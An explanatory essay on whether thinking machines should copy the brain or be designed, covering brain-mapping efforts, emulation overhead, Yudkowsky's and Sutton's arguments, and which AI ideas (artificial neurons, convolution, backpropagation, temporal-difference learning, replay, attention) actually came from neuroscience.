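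The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have reconstructed in this detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2 percent of the whole. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and by January 2025 people had checked about 1,700 of its axons. The MICrONS consortium also recorded the activity of this tissue while the mouse was alive, so researchers can compare structure and function in the same cells. The next target is ten cubic millimetres. Mapping the whole brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the most advanced electron microscopes. Recording all its neurons in action may be impossible, because light scatters too much in deep tissue. Researchers modelling a whole mouse brain would therefore have to infer how most cells behave from how they look.

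Models can also do well without any wiring data. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 900 minutes of recordings from the mouse visual cortex, and it can predict how individual neurons will respond to new films. The network does not reproduce the mouse's connections, so it is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. The Blue Brain Project built a model of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons by placing connections where the branches of model cells came close together, then removing enough of them to match measured densities. The model produced realistic activity, but critics objected that its wiring matched real cortex only statistically.

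Work on copying the human brain has produced a tiny map and a very large model. The map covers one cubic millimetre of cortex from an epilepsy patient, less than a millionth of the brain, and its first release included 104 fully checked cells. The model has 86 billion simulated neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and it ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on about 14,000 graphics chips. Its makers inferred the connections from brain scans far too coarse to show individual cells, then tuned the model until its activity resembled that of people in a scanner. The model shows that a machine can run that many simple neurons, but it contains no person's memories.

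In 2013 the neuroscientist Henry Markram won about €1 billion from the European Union to simulate the human brain, but the resulting Human Brain Project did not reach its goals, and its big promises hurt the field. On 2 November 2026 Stanford University announced a plan for a "digital twin" of the human brain, paid for by private donors. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans, collected from roughly 100 people over five years. The scans measure blood flow and the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that functional MRI, the blood-flow method, averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so the twin may learn to predict how regions respond but cannot contain anyone's synapses. Its usefulness and feasibility are already in dispute.

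In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main obstacles to be computing power and funding for scanning. They thought human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological detail was enough, and saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. The summary of the 2025 report concludes that the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms".

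### The emulation penalty

Even if we had the data and could run a faithful copy of a brain on a computer, it would probably be a wasteful way to get a machine that thinks. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), explains why with a pocket calculator. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, which takes its processor a few steps at most. It can also simulate a calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, while the simulated chip multiplies them. If the chip has 5,000 transistors and takes 1,000 clock ticks to finish, the laptop has to compute a transistor's state five million times to get the same answer.

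Byrnes later added a real example, the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz (three million clock ticks a second). In 2011, a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful software copy of the console struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, whose clock was a thousand times faster. But in the 1990s, people had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, only about eight times faster than the console, using copies that were good enough to play but needed patches for particular games and might get some of the picture slightly wrong. Another program made even more detailed copies of very old arcade machines by simulating every transistor. The fastest computer available in 2011 could not run even *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed that way.

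Clock speed is a crude measure, since a modern processor does more in each clock cycle than an old one. Still, the gap between a thousand and eight shows how much of the computation can go into reproducing details the player never notices.

A brain emulation would have the same kind of overhead. Neurons calculate using chemistry, and the software would use arithmetic to reproduce that chemistry. Byrnes mentions a proposal that the branches of certain cortical neurons do little more than combine signals with AND and OR, though he strongly suspects that they do other things too. If that were all that mattered, nearly all of the 1,000 operations per update in Sandberg and Bostrom's electrophysiology estimate would be overhead. Byrnes also thinks that the cerebellum exists largely to compensate for slow signals along nerve fibres. A faithful copy would still include its 69 billion neurons, though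 a program written for fast chips might not need anything like it.

Nobody knows how much extra computation a copy of the brain would need. Byrnes takes off a factor of about 100 when he estimates what a human-level machine would need, but admits he does so "without justification". The calculator probably exaggerates the possible saving, because processors have a built-in instruction for multiplying but none for whatever the cortex does. The console is a fairer comparison, but the people who copied it could study a machine designed by other people, with known instructions and a known clock. Nobody has extracted the brain's algorithm, so nobody can write a short version to compare with a copy. Some of the brain's work may have no short version. If thinking depends on trillions of separately adjustable connections, any program that thinks as well might have to store and update something similar.

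A working emulation could help researchers find out which details of the brain can be left out. They could pause it, run it again from the same point and remove one part after another, which they can't do with a living brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to need more detail than later ones, because at first nobody will know what is safe to leave out. Byrnes guesses that if an overcomplicated design for a human-level mind became widely known, somebody would work out within about three years which part made it work. Researchers can't yet use the worm to test his guess, because nobody has a faithful copy of one to take apart.

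## The case for deliberate design: the brain as a guide and not a template

A faithful copy of a brain would include everything evolution put there, useful or not. A designer would rather find out what each part is for and look for a better way to do it. Yudkowsky argued for this approach in his 2002 paper, which appeared in print in 2007. He called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template", and based his reasons on how natural selection works.

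### Evolution as a designer

Because natural selection has no foresight, a complicated ability has to grow out of parts that were already useful for something else. Yudkowsky suspects this is why people think in pictures and sounds. Our ancestors already had large brain areas for sight and hearing when they began to reason, and those areas used energy even when idle. Using them for imagined scenes took only small changes, whereas a human designer might have built a separate system.

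Evolution is also very bad at making two changes at once. Suppose two mutations help an animal when they occur together, but either one alone does harm, and each appears in one birth in a million. In a population with a million births per generation, each mutation turns up about once a generation and soon dies out. The pair turns up by chance about once in a million generations. An engineer who saw the benefit would make both changes on the same day. Yudkowsky writes in a later essay, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, that programmers can design a machine with a hundred interdependent elements in an afternoon, while natural selection needs millions of years for a complex new design.

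His best example is the genetic code. Cells build proteins from amino acids, and DNA specifies each amino acid with a codon, a group of three bases. The four bases allow 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 codons, but these stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so the other 43 are duplicates. Reassigning one to a new amino acid would widen the range of possible proteins. But that codon already appears in a great many genes, and all their proteins would change at once. A programmer could use search-and-replace to swap every existing copy of the codon for another that has the same meaning, but the organism would survive only if millions of other mutations made those swaps simultaneously.

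The real genetic code is not quite so rigid. Human cells use a 21st amino acid, selenocysteine, whose codon normally means stop. It codes for selenocysteine only where the gene's messenger RNA also carries a special marker, so the ordinary stop signals still work. Yudkowsky's account allows for such exceptions, because a change that disturbs nothing else can spread in small steps.

Programmers often refactor a working program, reorganising it without changing what it does, so that it will be easier to change later. Evolution never does this. As evidence of how conservative evolution is, Yudkowsky notes that the genes that divide a human embryo's brain into forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain have recognisable counterparts in the developing head of a fruit fly.

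Finally, deliberate reasoning arrived too recently for the rest of the brain to adapt to it. Yudkowsky estimates that modern humans have existed for 50,000 to 100,000 years, or 2,000 to 4,000 generations of 25 years. He thinks that is long enough for evolution to strengthen or weaken existing traits, but not to build complex new machinery. Selection can also produce only a limited amount of change in each generation, spread across every trait that varies. The newest abilities should therefore be the least refined, and the older parts of the brain they depend on should be poorly suited to supporting deliberate reasoning.

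All of this makes it likely that better designs than the brain exist. It is much weaker evidence that people can find them.

### Redesigning one part

Yudkowsky gives an example of what a designer might change. A sight or a word can call up a related memory in less than a second. He takes 200 spikes a second as a neuron's limiting speed, so the brain must do this in fewer than 200 sequential steps. He suggests that it might compare the present scene with every stored memory at once. He has no particular evidence for this, but the brain has enough neurons working in parallel to do it. A programmer in 2002 had nothing like the brain's 100 trillion synapses, but an ordinary processor could take two billion steps a second, ten million times as many as a neuron.

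So the programmer might keep the task but replace the algorithm, in Marr's terms, with one that needs many steps and few processors. Yudkowsky suggests "fuzzy hashing", a long calculation that gives each memory an address, usually the same one for similar memories. To find memories that resemble the present scene, the machine would calculate the scene's address and look there. It would miss some associations that are obvious to a person, but might compensate with longer chains of reasoning.

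AI engineers have mostly relied on parallel computation instead. They run the leading systems on chips that do thousands of calculations at once, and a standard transformer compares each new piece of text with all the earlier pieces in its context, which is close to the brute-force method. But many of these systems also work through hard problems in long written chains, one word after another, so Yudkowsky's guess about how a machine might compensate was a good one.

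### What a designed mind could have

Fast serial steps are one of ten advantages that Yudkowsky thinks a designed mind could have over a human one. The designed mind's simple, routine thoughts could run far faster than a person's, even if its hardest thinking did not.

An AI could also grow by adding hardware. By the estimates Yudkowsky cites, the capacity of the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most involved in planning, increased sixfold in the five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. When he wrote, computing power was doubling every 18 months, so an AI project could get the same increase by waiting 3.9 years, or sooner by spending more money. Several machines could also share memories and skills directly, or pool their hardware in a single larger mind. People can't combine their brains, so they have to cooperate instead, and Yudkowsky remarks that one human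 has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

For Yudkowsky's plans, the most important advantage of a designed mind is access to its own code. We can think about our thoughts, but we can't inspect or alter the neurons that produce them. A designed mind could examine how it forms memories or directs attention, and then change the procedure. Yudkowsky would give it a sense for program code, comparable to sight, because he thinks human programmers are like blind painters who put down one dot at a time. If its improvements made it better at making improvements, each round could lead to further ones. He calls such a system a seed AI, and he expects little from self-improvement until people have built a system that already has real intelligence.

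Several of these advantages turned out not to depend on deliberate design. Anyone who has a trained network can copy it or run it on more chips, and language models write working programs without a specially designed sense for code. But a trained system may not be able to make use of access to its own workings. A network's weights are numbers that any program can read, but nobody understands what most of them do, so a trained system could read all its own weights and still be unable to identify which ones to change.

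Yudkowsky also lists the brain's probable advantages over any machine that people could build on foreseeable hardware. If each signal at a synapse counts as one arithmetic operation, the brain had enormously more raw computing power than any supercomputer when he wrote. Neurons are naturally good at recognising and completing patterns, and software might need a great deal of computation to imitate this. The human mind has a long record of working. Evolution has probably refined the brain's simpler parts far more than a programming team of reasonable size could.

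The comparison between computers and brains in raw power has changed a great deal since then. Carlsmith's reference chip in 2020 cost $10,000 and could perform 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is one per second for each synapse in a brain whose neurons fire about once a second.

Yudkowsky's remark about polishing is more important, because it reveals a weakness in his own programme. A team that can't match evolution's polishing by hand needs an automatic process to do it. He thought an optimising compiler, which rewrites programs to run faster, would be a tiny step towards this, and that artificial evolution, applied to small parts with a clear measure of success, would be a somewhat larger one. But he asked why anyone building an intelligence should rely on unintelligent trial and error, and he hoped the AI would take over more of the work as it became more intelligent.

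Gradient descent now does this work, with no more understanding or foresight than evolution, since it follows only the local slope. But each step adjusts every weight in the network together, so it is much better than random mutation at making coordinated changes. Yudkowsky himself supplied part of the explanation for its success when he observed that flipping a single bit in an ordinary program usually crashes it, while a small change to a neural network makes it only a little better or worse. He therefore considered networks easier to train than code written by people.

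### The danger of leaving parts out

Although Yudkowsky would not copy the brain, he expected a designed mind to be roughly as complex as a human one, but less messy. He describes intelligence as a set of subsystems that depend on one another like organs, so removing one can make the whole system fail, just as removing the heart kills a person.

He blames much of AI's early failure on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence the way a few equations explain electromagnetism. Researchers picked out a single feature of the mind, such as logic or parallel processing, and ignored the rest. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had argued similarly in *Logical vs. Analogical* (1990) that AI had nothing as unifying as Maxwell's equations and that researchers should build systems from diverse parts, some neural networks and some symbolic.

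To show what happens when a designer leaves out a whole layer, Yudkowsky imagined researchers who didn't know how computers add and tried to build an adding machine by storing the answer to every possible sum, with one entry for 2 + 2 = 4 and another for 21 + 16 = 37. For numbers of 32 binary digits, they would need 2³² × 2³² entries, or about 18 billion billion. They might decide that arithmetic requires a vast store of common sense, when all they lacked was a short procedure that works on the digits. He thought that AI programs which stored knowledge as links between words had the same fault. Such a program might link "hamburger" to many other words, but if someone replaced every word with a random code, nothing in the program would show which code had meant "hamburger".

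His own design has five layers. The lowest is program code, which takes the place of neurons. The senses come next, followed by concepts, thoughts that combine concepts, and deliberation, in which a series of thoughts works towards a goal. To show how the layers cooperate, he asks the reader to picture a triangular light bulb. In less than a second, he saw a glass pyramid and its edges became smooth, because sharp glass is dangerous. On his theory, "triangular" and "light bulb" can combine like this only because the mind can build the picture in a visual layer beneath them.

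He wanted programmers to write the code and design the senses, but the machine would have to learn its concepts from experience. He thought programming the concept of a butterfly directly would produce something much poorer than what people learn by seeing butterflies.

Even so, language models pose a problem for his theory. The early ones were trained on text alone, with no visual layer, and still learned to combine concepts in new ways. Training may have produced some equivalent of the layers he described. If so, he was right about what a mind needs, but people didn't have to specify as much of it as he thought.

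Anyone who follows Yudkowsky's method has to decide which parts of the brain are safe to drop, which is harder than it looks. Evidence from brain damage suggests that the region that recognises faces, which might seem useful only to a social animal, also helps people develop other kinds of fine visual expertise. Yudkowsky therefore wants designers to simplify with "a healthy dose of anxiety". He accepts that replacing a part requires a correct theory of what it does, but denies that imitation avoids the problem. Neuroscientists' picture of vision is incomplete, so a system built from it might lack something essential. This is a good argument against partial copies, but it doesn't apply to a complete emulation.

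Yudkowsky's warning about missing parts is in tension with his criticism of evolution. If the brain is full of old arrangements that evolution could not reorganise, a designer may be able to leave out much of its complexity. If nearly every part still does something necessary, the brain's complexity is a fair measure of the work ahead, but there is also less reason not to copy it. Yudkowsky answers that evolution refined the small parts very well but arranged them less well. A designer should therefore look for a better arrangement while making sure that something still performs every important function.

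That position is consistent, but it doesn't indicate how much simpler than a brain a designed mind could be. Two designers could accept all of it and still disagree by a factor of a thousand about how much they would have to build.

### Likeness is not an explanation

A general likeness to the brain does not help much if a builder has to understand what each part does. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky (2008) compares relying on such likenesses to the magical belief that pouring water on the ground will bring rain. His example is someone who builds a neural network and expects it to think because it is parallel and complicated like a brain. He writes that the network's units resemble real neurons about as closely as a ball bearing resembles a foot, and that even real neurons are not enough for intelligence, since earthworms have them too.

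His main example compares a computer chip with an abacus. The chip can add because its makers understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors, if they work as specified, will carry it out, not because its beads of solder resemble the beads on an abacus. The proof would hold even if nobody had ever made an abacus, just as an aeroplane would fly if there had never been birds. If the chip outputs 5 for 2 + 2, an engineer can trace the fault. But someone who builds a network because it looks like a brain has no account of how it is supposed to work, so if it fails to think, there is no particular mistake to find.

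Yudkowsky also says that without the concept of addition he probably couldn't even make an abacus, because he wouldn't know which features of the beads mattered. An exact copy, like the mechanic's duplicate of a till, would avoid this difficulty.

In the discussion below the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that a likeness that seems superficial to one person may look structural to someone who understands the right abstraction. The later history of neural networks partly supports this objection. Brains and artificial networks both store what they learn in the strengths of many connections, and this may well be a deeper likeness than the one between beads on an abacus and beads of solder. It was a good reason to experiment with networks, but not to be confident that they would think. Yudkowsky also reasons by analogy in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, where he uses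 the history of evolution and human culture to predict what a self-improving AI would do. He concedes that this is "mere analogic reasoning" and good at best for qualitative predictions.

### What Yudkowsky said about neural networks

Deep networks later succeeded without the understanding Yudkowsky had asked for. They now solve open problems in mathematics, and the people who train them still can't explain in detail how. One later reader commented that the 2008 essay had aged poorly. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was attacking a bad argument for neural networks, not the networks themselves.

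Good evidence supports this defence. When readers complained that no serious researcher reasoned the way he described, Yudkowsky named a company, Artificial Development, which had raised millions of dollars for what he considered a project of that kind. He also said he had nothing but respect for researchers who knew that gradient descent is good for some things and not for others. Elsewhere in 2008 he praised backpropagation for working well on a wide range of practical problems. The philosopher Colin Allen reports that Yudkowsky also criticised the reasons of those who had expected early neural networks to be intelligent, accusing them of "wishful thinking" in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*.

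Even the passage that aged worst can be read this way. *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* says that you might as well build a computer in the form of a little person and hope it will walk as build a neural network and expect it to think. Yudkowsky allows one exception, for a network as similar to human brains as they are to each other. Taken strictly, this means that resemblance alone justifies expecting a network to think only when the resemblance is that close. A network quite unlike a brain might still think by other means, just as a chip can add without working like an abacus.

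But he also makes a stronger claim in the same essay. He challenges the builders of neural networks to explain, without mentioning the brain, how their algorithm will produce intelligence and what they mean by "intelligence". He then writes that "no one would succeed in designing Artificial Intelligence unless they could answer it", which is a prediction about which projects can work, whether or not their builders reason by analogy.

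It also agrees with what Yudkowsky had written six years earlier, in 2002. He knew then that a neural network with enough computing power could learn any problem with a gentle enough slope. But he wrote that such methods "are not substitutes for intelligence", and expected them at most to support the early stages of a larger design.

In December 2008 he published another essay, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. LessWrong, a website for discussing reasoning and AI, later invited readers to discuss it again in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. One reader rejected the idea that progress requires truly understanding what you are trying to make, and pointed out that machine learning routinely produced algorithms that nobody understood and that outperformed other methods. The reader was right, and the point applied to far more than the narrow programs of the time.

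The builders of language models could have met part of Yudkowsky's challenge without mentioning the brain. They could have said that a network has to capture a good deal about the world to predict text well, and that gradient descent keeps improving its predictions. But this explanation doesn't show beforehand which abilities will appear or how much training they will need, so it falls far short of the chip designer's proof.

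A more generous reading is that Yudkowsky thought ignorance made the task very hard, not impossible. In 2002 he pointed out that evolution had eventually produced general intelligence without any understanding. On this reading, he overestimated how hard the task was because he underestimated what a search without understanding could achieve on the computers that people would soon have. That is probably the best defence of his overall view, but his prediction about who would succeed was still false.

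The success of neural networks does not remove Yudkowsky's other reason for wanting to understand them, that people can find and correct faults in a machine they understand. He says that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people will conclude too early that they understand it. He also has not given up on a theory of intelligence. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online companion to a book he wrote with Nate Soares, compares the belief that intelligence is unknowable to vitalism, the old idea that life was something beyond ordinary atoms and molecules. Biologists eventually explained much about life, but farmers had already bred better animals for thousands of years without that understanding.

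## General learning methods, and what AI has taken from the brain

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton recommends that people design an AI's learning process and let that process find the contents of the mind, much as animal breeders choose the parents and let biology produce the offspring.

His argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. The available computing power hardly changes during a research project of a few years, so the easiest way for researchers to improve a program is to put their own knowledge into it. Once far more computing power is available, a simpler method that can use it performs better. Suppose that hand-built knowledge makes a program as good as a plain learning program with ten times the computing power, and that the power a dollar buys doubles every two years. The plain program then catches up in about six and a half years.

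This calculation assumes that the knowledge-based program gains nothing from the extra computing power. If both programs gained equally, the tenfold advantage would last forever. So the lesson depends on the claim that, in practice, built-in knowledge tends to stop a program from making good use of more computation. Sutton concedes that building in knowledge and using more computation need not conflict, but he thinks they usually do, because work on one takes time from the other and because hand-built knowledge complicates programs in ways that make them less suited to general methods.

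He cites four episodes as evidence. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, once programs combined it with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did much more computation won a 1970s competition against programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, trained networks replaced programs that researchers had written to look for edges and simple solids.

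Human knowledge played a larger part in these episodes than Sutton suggests. The chess machine, Deep Blue, judged positions using thousands of features, many of them tuned by hand with advice from grandmasters. In a reply to the essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that convolutional networks owe their success in vision partly to the human knowledge that an object stays the same wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton does mention convolution as one of the few assumptions that modern networks keep.

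A later experiment supports Sutton on that point. In 2020 researchers at Google cut pictures into small squares and fed them to a transformer, which has no convolution beyond that first step. When they trained it on 1.3 million images, it did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks. When they trained it on 300 million, it did as well or slightly better, so far more data made up for the missing built-in assumption.

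Sutton's essay criticizes "building in how we think we think", which relies on introspection and expert knowledge and has less to do with the brain than people often suppose. A learning rule taken from the brain would be a general method in his sense, so he would have no reason to object to it. Byrnes's plan to copy the cortex's learning algorithm and let it find the rest is therefore compatible with the lesson. Lake and colleagues' plan to equip machines with intuitive physics conflicts with it, at least if people write the physics themselves. Sutton considers the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and he lists simple ways of thinking about space and objects among the things researchers should stop trying to build in.

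### Whether language models fit the lesson

Language models seem to be the best example yet, since a simple training rule and an enormous amount of computation did what decades of hand-written grammar could not. But Sutton doubts that they are a success for general methods. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that language models use computation on a massive scale, but said they also build in a lot of human knowledge, since they learn by imitating what people have written. The supply of human writing is limited, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models eventually. Language models would then be one more case of researchers relying on human knowledge and regretting it.

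He also objects that a language model has no real goal. Training teaches it what a person would probably say next but gives it no feedback on whether saying so turned out well. An animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts. Sutton agrees with Zador and colleagues that researchers should start with animals, and he said in the interview that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding a human mind.

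The history of Go supports him. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned by imitating human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without any and beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to none. But when he made his complaint, developers had already begun to address part of it by training models on problems with checkable answers, which supply both a goal and a result. Imitation then serves as a head start, and the limited supply of human text matters less. His objection still applies in one respect, because these models, unlike a squirrel, mostly stop learning once training ends.

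### The artificial neuron and the convolutional network

Even if general methods account for most of AI's progress, some of those methods may have come from the brain. Zador and colleagues call neuroscience an "essential driver" of progress in AI. Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, writes in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) that the recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery". The disagreement is partly about what counts as neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues define it broadly enough to include psychology, so they can credit it with more of AI's ideas. It helps to ask of each main idea who had it first and how much the version in use today resembles anything in a brain.

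Students of the brain clearly had the artificial neuron first. McCulloch was a neurophysiologist and Pitts a logician, and their unit of 1943 fired if enough of its inputs were active. The unit in a modern network computes

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

where the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights, *b* shifts the threshold, and *f* is a simple function such as "keep the number if it is positive, otherwise output zero". The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added learning in 1958 with the perceptron, a machine that adjusted its weights from examples. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* puts the storage of information in the strengths of connections first among the principles AI has taken from neuroscience. The influence spread beyond AI, too. When John von Neumann set out the design of the modern digital computer in 1945,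 the only work he cited in 49 pages was McCulloch and Pitts's paper.

The modern unit resembles a neuron only loosely, since it has no spikes, chemistry or timing. Without *f*, it is a weighted sum of the kind that astronomers were fitting to data in the early nineteenth century, so engineers might have reached something similar without thinking about neurons.

Convolutional networks also began with a finding from neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel reported around 1960 that cells in a cat's visual cortex each respond to light in one small part of the cat's view. Kunihiko Fukushima based a layered network on their findings in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network of this type to read handwritten digits.

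The psychologist Samuel Gershman, one of Lake's co-authors in 2017, went back to the original recordings in 2024 and found that the engineers had departed from them on the most important point. If a picture has 100 by 100 pixels and the next layer has the same number of units, connecting every unit to every pixel takes 10,000 × 10,000 weights, or 100 million. Connecting each unit only to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels takes 250,000. If all the units also share one set of weights, so that the same small filter passes over the whole picture, the layer needs 25.

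The cortex offers a precedent for units that respond to small patches of an image, but not for sharing weights between them. Hubel and Wiesel's first paper described cells that differed in the shape of the patch they responded to, in its size (from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field) and in which eye could drive them. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel showed that the patches grow larger away from the centre of gaze. Sharing weights makes all the units shifted copies of one another, which cells in the cortex are not. This departure from the brain was extremely useful because it left so few weights to learn, and it gave the brain-inspired idea a good part of its practical value.

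### Learning from error

Backpropagation came from mathematics and engineering. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general method in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors in long calculations, and Paul Werbos suggested using it on neural networks later that decade. Psychology had a part in making it popular, since David Rumelhart, the first author of the influential 1986 paper on it, was a psychologist.

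No one yet knows whether brains do anything similar. Besides needing error information from far away, backpropagation has to send that information back through the same weights that carried the signal forward. Suppose neuron A drives neuron B through a weight of 0.7, and B's output is too high by 2. Ignoring the slope of *f*, the method passes 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 back to A as its share of the error. Signals cross a synapse in only one direction, so the error would need a separate return path with its own copy of the 0.7. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that small networks can still learn when the errors return through fixed random weights, because the forward weights gradually align with them. This approach did much worse in later tests on large sets of photographs. Lillicrap's result makes it plausible that a brain could approximate backpropagation, but it isn't evidence that any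 brain does.

Hinton, who spent much of his career trying to work out how the brain learns, came to suspect that backpropagation is better than whatever the brain uses, because digital networks seem to store far more knowledge in far fewer connections than brains do. Digital networks can also run as many identical copies. He thinks evolution could not have produced such a system because it uses too much energy.

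The closest match between an AI method and the brain is temporal-difference learning. The program keeps an estimate *V* of how much reward to expect from each situation, and after every step it calculates an error:

δ = *r* + *V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward it has just received. (The usual formula also discounts later rewards slightly.) Suppose an animal sees a light at unpredictable moments, and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. At first the animal expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. With practice *V*(light) rises to 1. The light now produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, because the animal was not expecting juice a moment earlier. The juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is −1. Recordings from monkeys in the 1990s showed dopamine neurons behaving much like this error. They fired at the juice at first, then at the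 light instead, and fell quiet when expected juice did not arrive.

Sutton had published the method in 1988, several years before anyone made the connection, so AI had the idea before neuroscience. Psychology came even earlier, since Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto had been trying to explain how animals learn to associate one event with another, as Pavlov's dogs did. Gershman accepts this but doubts that the animal data produced the algorithm. He points out that Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper on animal learning and their 1990 chapter rely on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter has the temporal-difference method. In between, Sutton and Barto had worked out what problem a learner faces when rewards come late. Once they understood that as an engineering problem, the animal data made better sense too.

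This is a fair argument against the idea that the data were enough, but a weaker argument that animals didn't matter, since Sutton and Barto might not have worked on the problem if they had not been interested in how animals learn. Since then, ideas have mostly moved from AI to neuroscience. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind improved their game-playing programs by having them predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. Three years later another DeepMind team, working with neuroscientists at Harvard, found signs of the same kind of prediction in the dopamine neurons of mice, where some cells responded as if the predicted reward were high and others as if it were low.

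Experience replay has a more complicated history. A program that learns from each event as it happens trains on a long run of nearly identical moments, which can erase what it learned before. DeepMind's Atari player of 2015 avoided this by storing its last million frames and training on small random samples of them. Without this store, its score on *Breakout* fell from about 317 to 10. Hassabis and colleagues say that theories of how the brain's memory systems work together directly inspired the method. In 1971, David Marr had proposed that memories are transferred from the hippocampus to the cortex during sleep, so there is a case for crediting theoretical neuroscience with the idea. But Long-Ji Lin had introduced replay into machine learning by 1992 for a practical reason, that experience is hard to collect and wasteful to use only once. The best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats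 were published two years later.

The two kinds of replay are only moderately alike. A rat's hippocampus replays events in sequence, speeded up and sometimes backwards, and it favours some experiences over others. The Atari program drew its memories at random to break up their sequence.

### Attention and the transformer

Attention entered AI through translation. In 2014 most translation networks had to compress an entire sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, and they did badly on long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, working with Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, let the network look back at every word of the original and weight each one by its relevance to the next word of the translation. Bahdanau later recalled that the idea came from school exercises in English, when his eyes had moved back and forth between the two texts. The inspiration was therefore human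 behaviour, though it came from his memory of his own rather than from laboratory research. Attention's success is awkward for Sutton, because the method is very close to building in how we think we think.

In the version that language models use, the network computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with another word's key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. A high total means the second word is relevant to the first. In "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", suppose that "it" scores 2 against "trophy" and 0 against "suitcase". To convert these scores into shares, the network raises *e* to each one, which gives 7.39 and 1, and then divides each result by their sum. If these were the only two words, "it" would take 88 percent of its new information from the value of "trophy"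 and 12 percent from the value of "suitcase".

Zador and colleagues describe attention as loosely inspired by the brain, and "loosely" seems right. According to the essay in The Transmitter, most neuroscientists use the word differently, to mean the way expectation or deliberate effort makes the brain process some signals more fully than others. It is also hard to imagine neurons doing the arithmetic. Most of a network multiplies signals by stored weights, roughly as synapses do, but attention multiplies one set of signals by another.

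The transformer, which a team at Google introduced in 2017, takes the least from the brain. Until then, the leading language networks were recurrent, meaning they took in one word at a time and fed their own activity back into themselves, somewhat as circuits in the brain do. They were slow to train because each step had to wait for the one before. The error signal also weakened from step to step. If it shrinks by a tenth each time, less than 0.003 percent of it is left after a hundred steps. The transformer replaces the feedback with attention, which connects any two words directly. It processes all the words of a training text at once, which suits the chips used to train it.

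The result is strangely unlike a brain. A transformer has no activity that continues from one moment to the next, so each word carries a tag marking its position. It also lacks the usual kind of working memory. After writing each word, it adds the word to its input and rereads the whole text. According to the essay, ChatGPT can't wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it runs a separate program. Newer networks such as Mamba bring back some recurrence, but they don't follow the brain closely either, because digital computers allow many operations that would be difficult for neurons.

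Neuroscientists have since found similarities between transformers and the brain. James Whittington and colleagues showed in 2022 that a transformer with a suitable way of tracking position is mathematically close to an existing model of the hippocampus. Nobody used this similarity to invent the transformer, so it isn't something AI took from the brain. It may mean that the two systems solve a similar problem in a similar way.

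The same caution applies to other features of AI that have counterparts in the brain. The essay lists dropout, a training trick that switches units off at random, as inspired by the way synapses sometimes fail to transmit. But in the 2014 paper that set out dropout in full, its inventors gave a different motive, comparing it to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes and so favours genes that work well alongside many different genes.

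### Which way the ideas flowed

Gershman concludes that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. The cases above support this for the last forty years, and less well for the period before. The two ideas that AI clearly took from neuroscience, the artificial neuron and the layered network with local connections, rest on work from before the mid-1960s. Duarte's analysis of which papers cite which points to the same type of idea. According to The Transmitter, much of what AI takes from neuroscience is "classical concepts", while most of what neuroscience takes from AI is tools. Duarte also finds that the connection between the fields is real and growing, though narrow.

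Gershman has a more general objection, which would also apply to future borrowing. Brain-inspired researchers usually say they want the brain's principles, not its details, but nobody can find a principle in recordings of neurons without knowing what kind of structure to look for. That knowledge has usually come from outside biology. Claude Shannon's theory of communication led to the idea that the senses encode information efficiently. The physics of magnets and gases led to models of how networks of neurons store memories, and the statistics of decision-making led to models of how the brain weighs evidence. An AI researcher hoping to find a new algorithm in the brain would therefore already need something close to that algorithm.

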